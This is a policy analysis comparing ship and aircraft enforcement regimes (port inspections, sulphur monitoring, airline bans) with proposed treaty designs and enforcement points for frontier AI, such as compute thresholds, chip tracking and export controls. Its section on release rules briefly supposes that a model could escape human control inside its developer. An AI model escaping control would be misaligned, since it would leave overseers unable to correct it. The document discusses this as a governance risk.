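|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
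| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The method tests whether a flag's detention rate is clearly above or below 7%. For *N* inspections, the black list starts at 0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93) detentions, and the upper limit for the white list is 0.07*N* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93). A flag with 100 inspections is on the white list with up to 2 detentions and on the black list with 12 or more.

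A flag on the white list can therefore have a worse record than one on the grey list. Officers detained South Korean ships in 4.1% of inspections, but South Korea is on the grey list because 219 inspections are too few to show that its true rate is below 7%. Panama has a higher rate but is on the white list because its ships have had enough inspections. The 7% threshold is also well above the average detention rate, so a place on the white list is weak evidence of quality.

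Critics call registers such as Panama's "flags of convenience" because owners with no connection to the country can register ships there. These registers have a reason to be lenient, because they earn fees from shipowners, who can switch flags if the rules become too strict. Port inspections counter this incentive, because when many of a flag's ships are detained, all its ships face more frequent checks.

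This pressure seems to have worked on the largest registers. Panama spent several years on the grey list, and critics accused it of harbouring substandard ships and tankers from the "shadow fleet", which carries sanctioned oil. It returned to the white list after purging ships from its register, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”*. But a register can improve its record by expelling bad ships, which can then look for a more lenient flag instead of being repaired.

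Owners can also shop for a certifier. Many flag states authorise private companies to survey ships for them, and the shipowner normally pays the company. Between 2023 and 2025, officers blamed the certifier DNV for faults behind 26 detentions in 18,350 inspections. For a group of small certifiers that the Paris MoU does not list by name, the figure was 35 detentions in 342 inspections.

### Measuring sulphur from a distance

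Scientists can estimate the sulphur in a ship's fuel without boarding the ship. Instruments on bridges, aircraft or drones measure the sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide in its exhaust. Because ship fuel is about 87% carbon, the percentage of sulphur in the fuel is roughly 0.232 times the sulphur dioxide the exhaust adds to the air, in parts per billion, divided by the carbon dioxide it adds, in parts per million. If a plume adds 4.3 parts per billion of sulphur dioxide and 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the fuel contains about 0.10% sulphur, which is the limit in an emission control area. Scientists identify the ship from wind data and its radio signal.

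Standard instruments have an error of about 0.08 percentage points, so their operators usually count a ship as non-compliant only if the reading is above about 0.18%. A ship burning fuel with 0.15% sulphur, which is 50% over the limit, would usually pass. The results below, which Mellqvist and Conde compiled, therefore leave out small violations.

| Place and method | Period | Ships measured | Share clearly over the limit |
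|---|---|---|---|
| English Channel near the edge of the area, aircraft | September 2016 | About 75 | 13% |
| Danish waters, aircraft | 2015–2016 | 820 | 6–8% |
| Middle of the Baltic, aircraft | August 2017 | About 112 | 6% |
| Approaches to St Petersburg, from a ship | October 2018 | 175 | 5% |
| Gothenburg harbour, fixed station | 2016–2017 | About 8,000 | 1–2% |
| Great Belt bridge, fixed station | 2015–2016 | 2,511 | 5% |
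| Great Belt bridge, fixed station | 2019–2020 | 9,368 | 1.4% |

More ships broke the limit far from port than near it. The 13% in the Channel represents only about ten ships, but the Baltic aircraft survey also found several times the rate at the Great Belt bridge in the same year. The rates later fell almost everywhere, and Mellqvist and Conde put the 2020 average for northern Europe at 0.5%.

None of these figures separates ships whose flag states wanted the limit from ships whose flag states did not. But ships registered in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accounted for 35% of Paris MoU inspections in 2025. If they made up a similar share of traffic at the Great Belt bridge in 2019–2020, at least 96% of them complied, even if every violator there was registered in one of those three states.

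Lee, Pasternak and colleagues used a research aircraft to measure emissions from ships outside the emission control areas (*SO2 and NOx emissions from ships in North-East Atlantic waters*, 2025). In 2019, when the worldwide limit was 3.5% sulphur, 8 of 19 ships in the open ocean exceeded it. In 2021 and 2022, after the limit had fallen to 0.5%, 5 of 78 did. Inside the European control area they found 2 violators among 33 ships, and none among those measured at the Port of Tyne. The samples are small, but they suggest that most owners obey even where no inspector can see them.

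One large container ship shows how precisely a crew can adjust to a boundary. In 2019 Lee and colleagues measured its sulphur at 4.29% off Portugal, well over the worldwide limit, and at 0.06% in the English Channel. The ship had no listed scrubber, a device that washes sulphur from exhaust, so the crew had probably changed fuel.

### Why most ships comply

Fines alone probably don't explain compliance. Mellqvist and Conde report penalties of up to €50,000 in Denmark, but an owner could save more than that on one round trip to the Baltic. Detention can cost far more than a fine, because the ship earns nothing while it waits and a customer may cancel the contract.

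Better targeting has also raised the risk of being caught. The Belgian coastguard's aircraft has carried a sniffer since 2015, and scientists send readings from suspect ships to port inspectors, according to Van Roy, Merveille and colleagues' *The Role of Belgian Airborne Sniffer Measurements*. The readings help inspectors who can sample only a few ships decide which ones to check. In Belgian waters, the share of ships with more than 0.4% sulphur in their fuel fell from 4.9% in 2018 to 1.1% in 2019, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Surveillance of Sulfur Fuel Content in Ships at the Great Belt Bridge*.

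The worldwide limit of 2020 also helped, because owners who already had to buy 0.50% sulphur fuel saved less by burning it illegally inside a control area. Since March 2020, MARPOL has barred ships without scrubbers from carrying fuel above 0.50% for their own use. Port officers can therefore enforce the limit for the open ocean, since carrying the fuel is a violation even if nobody saw the ship burn it. These changes cannot fully explain the improvement in 2019, although some owners may have switched early.

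Some crews still adjust to the monitoring. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2018) found that 22 of 404 ships were clearly over the limit in late 2017, with no clear geographical pattern. The agency (2020) later reported that by 2020 violations were concentrated north of the two bridges with fixed sensors, and that ships seemed to be running their scrubbers more economically. It thought that crews knew about the flights and were adapting, and took this as evidence that surveillance deters violations. The new pattern could also mean that some crews had learned where the sensors were.

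The rules removed most of the sulphur despite some cheating, and the air got cleaner. State of Green credits the stricter 2015 limit with halving air pollution in Denmark, which presumably refers to sulphur dioxide. In the open Atlantic, Lee and colleagues found that the average sulphur reading fell from 3.03% in 2019 to 0.31% in 2021.

### Rules that only the flag state can check

Nitrogen oxide emissions are harder to police because they depend on the engine as well as the fuel, so testing a fuel sample is not enough. The flag state or its certifier approves the engine type, and a port officer mostly has to rely on the certificate.

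The limit applies to a weighted average of emissions at four engine loads. For most engines, full load counts for 20%, three-quarter load for 50%, and half and quarter load for 15% each. Suppose an engine emits 3.0 grams per kilowatt-hour at the two higher loads, 3.5 at half load and 5.0 at quarter load. Its average is just under 3.4 grams, the strictest limit for slow engines, so it complies. But when the ship moves slowly near a city, at quarter load, a sniffer would record emissions almost 50% above the limit even though the engine isn't in violation.

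Satellites might eventually help identify ships that break emission rules. The European instrument TROPOMI can distinguish the nitrogen dioxide plumes of individual ships, and *Anomalous NO2 emitting ship detection with TROPOMI satellite data and machine learning* (2023) proposes a way to find ships that emit far more than a model predicts. The readings are noisy, so for now they are better suited to choosing ships for inspection than to proving a violation.

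The flag state also decides whether to prosecute violations on the high seas, even when a port state supplies the evidence. A flag state that competes with others to register ships has little reason to be strict.

### Audits and bans in aviation

Governments use access to airports to put pressure on other governments' regulators. Since 1999 ICAO has audited how well states supervise aviation safety. The auditors check a state's laws, inspector training, and procedures for licensing crews and certifying airlines. ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern" about a state, but it cannot ground that state's airlines.

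The United States and the EU penalize poor airline supervision. The US Federal Aviation Administration has run its own assessments of other states since 1992. If a state fails, its airlines cannot open new routes to the United States, although they can usually keep existing ones. Since 2006 the EU has published a list of airlines barred from its airports, which can include every airline that a particular state supervises.

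Several states improved after losing access or status. ICAO published a safety concern about Thailand in June 2015, and the United States downgraded the country that December. Thai officials re-examined their airlines, ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, and the United States restored Thailand's rating in 2025. Mexico lost its top American rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. The EU barred all Indonesian airlines in 2007, began to readmit them in 2009 and cleared the last of them in 2018.

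These cases have no comparison group, and Thailand and Indonesia also wanted to protect their tourism. By contrast, airlines from the Democratic Republic of the Congo were on the EU's first list in 2006 and remained barred in 2025. Few of them could have expected to fly to Europe anyway, so they lost little from the ban, and the state may also have lacked the money and staff to reform. Audits also measure how well a regulator works, not how many aircraft crash.

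### Ships that never call

Port inspections and airline bans work only if the ship or aircraft passes through a place the coalition controls. Scientists traced illegal CFC-11 without such a checkpoint, but Chinese authorities still had to close the plants. An AI model might never physically enter the coalition's territory.

The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships now pass its members' coasts without calling at their ports, which puts them outside its inspection system. Many are old tankers carrying Russian oil to Asia. They load in Russia, a port state that the Paris MoU suspended in May 2022.

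Some of these tankers sail under false flags, claiming registration in a state that has not registered them. No flag state supervises such a ship, and its certificates are worthless. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala* after finding that it had no valid flag. In September French forces boarded the *Boracay*, which claimed to be registered in Benin, and the ship sailed on within days. In January 2026 they boarded the *Grinch*, another tanker suspected of sailing under a false flag, in the Mediterranean.

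The law of the sea lets warships board a vessel that they reasonably suspect has no nationality, so a ship flying a false flag loses some legal protection. But stopping a tanker at sea is slower and more dangerous than inspecting one in port, so a coalition can do it occasionally but hardly 16,000 times a year. When Estonia tried to stop the tanker *Jaguar* in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace.

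### What inspection data miss

Officers choose to inspect ships they suspect, so a detention rate does not measure the share of all ships that are unsafe or dirty. The US Coast Guard reported a detention rate of only 0.85% for 2025 in its *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). The gap with Europe could reflect better ships, different ways of choosing which ships to inspect, or different standards for detention.

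The number of faults recorded also depends on what officers look for. Ballast-water deficiencies in the Paris MoU region rose from 965 in 2024 to 1,591 in 2025. Officers there ran a campaign on ballast water with their counterparts in Asia and the Pacific from September to November 2025, as World Ports' *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025* reports. Air-pollution deficiencies rose from 851 to 979 in the year the Mediterranean sulphur limit took effect. Neither increase proves that compliance got worse.

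The Paris MoU has said that its recent detention rates are significantly higher than before the pandemic. That is true compared with 2019, when the rate was 2.99%, but the rate was almost 3.9% in 2016 and 2017. The agency found no single type of fault behind the rise.

The records also don't cover ships once they stop visiting ports where they would be inspected. Paris MoU officers inspected Russian-flagged ships 83 times between 2023 and 2025, but only four of those inspections were in 2025. None of the four led to a detention, which is almost no evidence of how the rest of the Russian fleet behaves.

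## Treaty designs for frontier AI: how each route would work

The coalition behind the North-East Atlantic limits could use a treaty that nearly every shipping nation had already joined and that had an annex on air pollution and a procedure for changing it. No widely joined treaty has an annex on frontier AI that its members could tighten by vote. Two recent agreements come closest, one drawn up at the Council of Europe and one led by China.

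### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed it. It takes effect once five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the Council's member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. No other signatory had done so by September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The convention therefore still needed four ratifications, at least three of them from member states, since the EU is not one.

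According to Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal. A government gets credit for supporting human rights as soon as it signs, while ratifying may require a vote in parliament and changes to national law.

The convention would be a poor place to put limits on training even if it were in force. Article 3 of the text approved in May 2024 excludes national defence, and parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company trains a model before anyone can use it, so a limit on training would fall mostly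 outside the convention.

The convention has no technical annex. The Council's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment, and then every party must accept it, so any party can veto it. If 39 of 40 parties accepted an amendment, the amendment would fail. Under MARPOL's rules for annexes, the same amendment would bind the 39, and the remaining party could exempt itself but not block the amendment.

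Existing parties can also veto some new members. A state outside the Council that took no part in the drafting, such as China, can join only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite it.

A coalition could avoid the amendment rule by writing a separate protocol on frontier AI, with its own annex and tacit acceptance procedure. The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and article 27 lets two or more parties apply their own agreement as long as it is consistent with the convention's purpose. But the protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, so it would offer the coalition little more than a new treaty would.

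### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. That brought the total to 37.

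The organisation's official aim is to promote cooperation and "healthy, orderly development" of AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions no power to adopt binding standards and no voting procedure. The organisation could still gain a larger role later, as the IMO did. The IMO began as a "consultative" organisation, and its authority over ships' fuel came from MARPOL, a treaty that states negotiated years afterwards.

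Membership may be a bigger obstacle than either body's legal powers. The United States has signed the European convention but not the Shanghai agreement, and China has done the reverse, so a vote in either body could bind at most one of the two leading AI powers. States can belong to both. Georgia has signed the Shanghai agreement and is also listed as a signatory of the convention in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. But a few shared members would not give either body authority over both the United States and China.

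### Designs for a new treaty

Most proposals for a new treaty would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. National and regional laws have generally used higher thresholds. The EU uses 10^25, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26.

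In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an early design with a threshold of 10^24. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries instead of companies, much as ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines. To be certified, a country would have to regulate its AI developers to an international standard. Members would refuse goods from uncertified countries if AI was used in the supply chain, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

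The import ban would be hard to apply. Members of the ozone treaty dropped a similar plan for products made with CFCs, partly because tests could not always detect the chemicals. Customs officers would find it even harder to tell from a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. They could check only where goods came from, but that would turn the ban into a general trade embargo, which members would be more reluctant to impose. Chip controls look more practical because the chip itself is the regulated item.

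Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional treaty" that would let companies develop models above a compute threshold only under rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

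The tests may not be good enough to support such decisions. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the result considerably, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. The proposal partly addresses this problem because it also includes audits of security and management, so a pause need not depend on one test. The institutes would still face a difficult political task, since each belongs to a government that may want its own companies to stay ahead.

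A plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress toward AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and monitor those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller training runs would need no approval.

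A design for middle powers assumes that neither superpower will cooperate at first. Countries too weak to compete in the AI race would restrict trade in AI with outsiders and punish dangerous development more severely as it advanced. The agreement would take effect when its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. It would use inspection rules from a plan such as MIRI's and add pressure to accept them.

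| Design | Founders | Rule | Who decides | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries (2023) | Any willing states | Each country must regulate its developers to an international standard | An international organisation certifies countries | Members restrict imports made with AI and may withhold chips |
| Conditional treaty (2025) | Not limited to particular states in its summary | Audits for all models above a compute threshold | A network of AI safety institutes can pause development | Its summary mentions no penalties |
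| MIRI's agreement (2025) | United States and China | No training above 10^24 operations, and limits on research | An Executive Council, at first of the two founders | Export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of their projects |
| Middle-power agreement | States with 20% of world GDP and 20% of population | No development of superintelligence | Members agree on red lines and penalties beforehand | Trade restrictions, rising to complete economic isolation |

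These designs use pressure from outside the treaty or begin with the powers that matter most. None relies mainly on outvoting unwilling powers. That seems realistic, because no great power has yet consented in advance to AI rules the way states did to rules on ships and ozone.

### The voting route: a threshold in an annex

Suppose states agreed to a treaty whose annex sets a training-compute threshold, and they copied MARPOL's amendment procedure, which takes at least 22 months from circulation to entry into force. Suppose also that the parties want to regulate all models at or above a certain level of capability, and that training a model to that level takes 10^25 operations when the amendment is proposed.

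Meanwhile, developers keep making training more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for the same capability falls over 22 months by a factor of 3^(22/12), or about 7.5. By the time the amendment takes effect, a company can legally build the model that the parties had in mind with only about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, and without telling anyone.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. The compute needed falls 3.6-fold in 22 months if efficiency only doubles each year, but almost 13-fold if it quadruples.

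The other procedures are faster. The table again assumes a starting point of 10^25 operations and a tripling each year.

| Procedure | Minimum time | Compute then needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| MARPOL annex, from circulation | 22 months | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Ozone adjustment, from circulation | About 12 months | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Aviation annex, from submission to states | About 3 months | 7.6 × 10^24 |
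| Revision every two months | 2 months | 8.3 × 10^24 |

The procedures take even longer than these figures suggest, because the figures leave out the time governments spend drafting and negotiating. The North-East Atlantic area will have taken almost five years from the start of joint work to entry into force. Over that period, a yearly tripling in efficiency would cut the compute needed by a factor of well over 100.

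Several proposals provide for regular revision of thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who suggested the threshold of 10^21, would have the parties review it in Geneva at least once a year. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a threshold may need revision as often as "every couple of months". No large treaty conference could meet, negotiate and vote that often, so someone else would need the power to revise the threshold.

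### Who should be able to change the number

The treaty could avoid repeated votes by lowering the threshold automatically, for example to a third of its previous level each year. States that wanted a looser rule would then have to assemble a majority to stop the next cut. This would reverse the default, as tacit acceptance did for shipping. The ozone treaty already lowers its limits in steps on fixed dates.

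An automatic schedule can also be wrong. After four years of such cuts, a threshold of 10^25 operations would fall to about 1.2 × 10^23. If efficiency had only doubled each year, the capability the parties meant to regulate would still take 6.3 × 10^23 operations, five times as many. The treaty would cover models much weaker than intended. Even an accurate schedule would bring in more developers over time, perhaps including universities, and inspectors would have to track them all.

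A small technical board could correct the compute threshold more often. The board's role would be easier to defend if the parties voted on the level of capability to regulate and the board only calculated how much compute that level currently required. The treaty could limit the board further by letting it cut the threshold by no more than half every six months, and by cancelling each cut after a year unless the parties confirmed it. Halving the threshold every six months would reduce it to a quarter each year, which would be enough to keep up if efficiency tripled each year.

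But estimating the required compute involves judgments that experts dispute, such as whether to count only the initial training or also later training and the compute a model uses to answer questions. If only initial training counted, a company might stay below the threshold and improve the model afterwards. Governments would therefore try to influence the board's method, and a state with leading developers would have the most at stake. Capability is no easier to measure directly because current tests are weak, so compute remains attractive as a first filter.

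Changes that only the parties can make could require a double majority, like the ozone treaty's, to protect states that host leading developers. An amendment would need a majority of those states and a majority of the others. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, each would have a veto, because a majority of two is both. If five states counted, three could outvote the other two. Whether a coalition could bind a reluctant superpower would therefore depend on how the treaty defined a host state.

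A superpower would see this too, and might refuse to join a treaty in which it could be outvoted. If it joined and lost a vote, it could leave. This suggests a vote would work best for adjusting a limit that the main powers have already accepted in principle, as the ozone treaty's parties did when they made phase-out dates earlier.

### The regional route: the EU's AI Act

The EU can already regulate frontier models without a treaty. Its AI Act of 2024 treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

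These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

The EU AI Act resembles port state control because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Like the American double-hull rule, it could also influence what companies do elsewhere.

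The EU can also change its threshold faster than the parties to a treaty could change theirs. The Commission may amend it, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Two institutions can object, compared with more than a hundred states under MARPOL.

The EU could take its plan for tankers to the IMO, but it has no global body that could turn its law on frontier AI into a rule for everyone. It might instead offer to recognise other countries' rules as equivalent, much as the Commission has proposed to let airlines deduct what they pay under the global offsetting scheme. That could produce a network of similar national laws, but it would not bind any state that dissented.

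Companies might also release their best models late in Europe, or not at all, and Washington might retaliate as it did over aircraft. The Act is more likely than the aviation charge to survive such pressure, since testing and reporting probably cost a developer much less than losing the European market. But it has this advantage because it requires little. It does not cap training, and it exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. A coalition that wanted a strict limit could copy the EU's method but would have to expect stronger resistance.

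### The trade route: a coalition of middle powers

The middle-power agreement would use trade more aggressively than the ozone treaty did. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict AI services from them. If an outsider kept pursuing dangerous research, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete isolation. They would agree on each red line and its penalty in advance and act together, so that no member would face all the retaliation alone.

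The agreement would take effect once its members' combined GDP and population reached set thresholds. The EU has roughly a sixth of the world's GDP but only about a twentieth of its people, so it would need populous partners. India alone could supply most of the missing population. The population requirement also helps make the agreement look like more than a club of rich countries.

The middle-power agreement could reach both its thresholds without including any leading AI developer. Its members might then bear the cost of the trade restrictions while the activity they wanted to stop continued elsewhere. The ozone treaty, by contrast, took effect only when states with two-thirds of world consumption of the regulated chemicals had joined.

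Barrett and Dannenberg's model of trade threats points to the same problem. When outsiders can retaliate, a state joins only if more than half of the others are already members, and the proposal's threshold of 20% of world GDP is far short of that. According to the proposal, a low threshold lets countries show each other that they are willing to act, without needing a superpower to lead. Penalties would also start small. As membership grew, joining would become more attractive, and each superpower might eventually be tempted to join to isolate its rival.

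A coalition could have more influence than its share of the world economy suggests, since the model assumes that all states are alike. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes them on machines that only ASML produces. ASML is Dutch, so the Netherlands could matter more to this coalition than several larger economies. But the Dutch government would have to give up valuable exports and defy the US government, and would have little reason to do so alone.

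The import restrictions may be harder to sustain. Members' businesses would lose AI services that foreign competitors could still use, and would press their governments for exemptions. Supporters can argue that these losses are small compared with human extinction or permanent domination by one country, but that will persuade only governments that take those dangers seriously. Those governments would then have to justify the losses to voters who may not share their concern.

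The most radical part of the proposal would let members treat extremely dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Members could agree to this among themselves, but a treaty cannot take rights away from a state that has not joined it. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a targeted state would deny that training a model is an armed attack. Even if the legal argument succeeded, using force against a nuclear-armed state would be enormously dangerous for middle powers.

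Timing could also defeat the agreement. Its designers accept that a superpower that believes it is close to decisive superiority may tolerate complete isolation for a while. For the trade route to work, members must therefore act before AI systems take over much of AI research, but at that stage the danger may still seem too remote to justify the cost.

### Starting with the United States and China

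MIRI's plan makes the United States and China the founders, so they don't have to be brought in later. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but no one else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two would therefore have to agree with each other and then bring in or restrain everyone else, by offering access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions.

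An Executive Council of two states could revise a threshold within days if both agreed. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council makes the agreement more flexible and reflects where power lies. They would let the council admit other important states.

Other governments could object to accepting rules that two rivals could change at any time. Tomuschat's doubt about advance consent is especially serious here, because those governments would have no vote. A treaty could give the other members a right to object to changes, as ICAO's members can to a Council standard, though this would slow rule changes somewhat.

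The plan restricts research as well as training so that the threshold of 10^24 FLOP stays useful for longer. Otherwise, better training methods would let developers build more capable models without crossing it. But governments would have to police ideas and interview researchers, which is far more intrusive than measuring fuel or counting chips. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and that governments already restrict some research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

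The largest question is why either superpower would give up a possible lead. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, argues that a superintelligence nobody can control, unlike a nuclear weapon, would give the country that built it no advantage, because it would destroy that country too. For similar reasons, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive alliance between former enemies who face a common threat.

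This argument depends on how likely a government thinks disaster is. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, losing control of AI at −1,000, and a halt by everyone at zero. If it thinks the chance of losing control is 5%, racing is worth 95 − 50 = 45, so it races. At 20%, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave in 2023 as his estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome, racing is worth 80 − 200 = −120, so it prefers a halt. With these numbers, the government prefers a halt once it puts the chance above about 9%.

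A pessimistic government still has little reason to stop alone, because a rival's model could cause the same disaster. It would stop if it believed its rival would too. A treaty can help each government believe this, but only if both are pessimistic enough, because a government that still thinks it can win safely has an incentive to cheat.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The way the case is presented could also narrow its support. In the preamble of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the parties declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". A government worried mainly about cyberattacks or unemployment might accept the same limits but refuse to sign that sentence. Since Scher and colleagues argue that a halt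 would also help with other dangers, they would lose little from a less specific preamble.

### Limits on training and limits on release

A coalition also has to choose which activity to limit. A training rule stops a company from building a model, while a release rule lets the company build it but controls whether customers can use it. The two rules need different member states and different kinds of enforcement.

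Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a release rule in June 2026. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a rule under which independent assessors would test models above a compute threshold. The government could then block or reverse a release if the assessors found an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

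Countries without AI developers could adopt a release rule, because they can refuse a model access to their markets. They could put the required tests in an annex and change them as the science improves. An importing country may also find a release rule easier to justify to its trading partners, since it applies the same tests to foreign and domestic models.

However, a release rule can come too late. Before release, a developer could use a model to automate its own research, or the model could escape human control inside the company. Automated research and loss of control are two of Amodei's four areas. Thieves could also steal the model before any assessor approved it. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot in practice reverse the release, because anyone can keep a copy.

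Assessors would also have to decide what a test result means. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that cannot perform a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous in the real world. Answering questions about biology, for example, is not the same as helping a beginner make a weapon. He recommends tests that would convince policymakers of a danger. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers provide evidence of safety. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, since Righetti's approach would allow the model and theirs would hold it back.

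A training rule can take effect earlier than a release rule and also covers models that companies intend to keep for themselves. But it needs the cooperation of the countries where the training takes place, or at least a way to detect and stop the training from outside. Few coalitions could manage that without the United States and China. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for an American–Chinese agreement, argues that even a perfect treaty signed by 100 nations would not matter without those two. He is probably close to right about a limit on training. But a hundred nations that agreed on a release rule could still keep an unapproved model out of much of the world market, though they could not stop its developer from using it at home.

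## Evidence on enforcing rules for AI training and release

Port officers can enforce a fuel limit because most ships eventually have to enter a port. A coalition that wanted to limit frontier AI would need to enforce its limits at some other point that developers can't avoid. The candidates are the factories that make AI chips, the borders the chips cross, the data centres that house them, the cloud companies that rent them out, and the markets where developers sell their models.

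### Chip factories

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make them. TSMC makes the chips on ASML's machines and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory. Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands therefore control most of the supply. Their inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and track the chip to the data centre that installs it.

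Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the known factories. They are judging only technical feasibility, but Taiwan would need an extraordinary reason to shut down its most important industry.

Export controls on chip-making equipment have not stopped every prohibited shipment. In February 2026 the American manufacturer Applied Materials paid a $252 million penalty to settle a case over equipment it had exported to a blacklisted company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The bureau (BIS), which enforces American export controls, also reports that partner countries' rules on such equipment still don't match its own. China makes some AI chips itself, and foreign inspectors could not count those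 without its consent.

The states that control the supply chain have begun to work together, but not on limiting AI. In December 2025, the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others announced the Pax Silica Declaration on securing the supply of AI technology and semiconductors, and ten more countries signed in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### Chip exports

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and its rules still apply when a foreign buyer resells the chips. Officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visit some buyers to check that the goods are where they should be.

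These visits are rare. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS selected 642 of the 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 for a check after shipment, or about one in 14,600. Officers never carried out 23 of the checks, and BIS failed to close another 76 on time. Managers learned of these problems only from the audit. The 9.3 million exports include many harmless goods, so the ratio does not show what share of AI chips officers checked. The missed checks are more worrying, because BIS had chosen those shipments for scrutiny.

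BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, covering every kind of goods it controls. The 27 countries of the Paris MoU carried out almost nine times as many ship inspections in 2025. BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Its enforcement arm had $87 million in 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

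A single smuggling scheme can involve far more money than that. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. After the real servers had gone to China, the men allegedly set up dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers for an inspection. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

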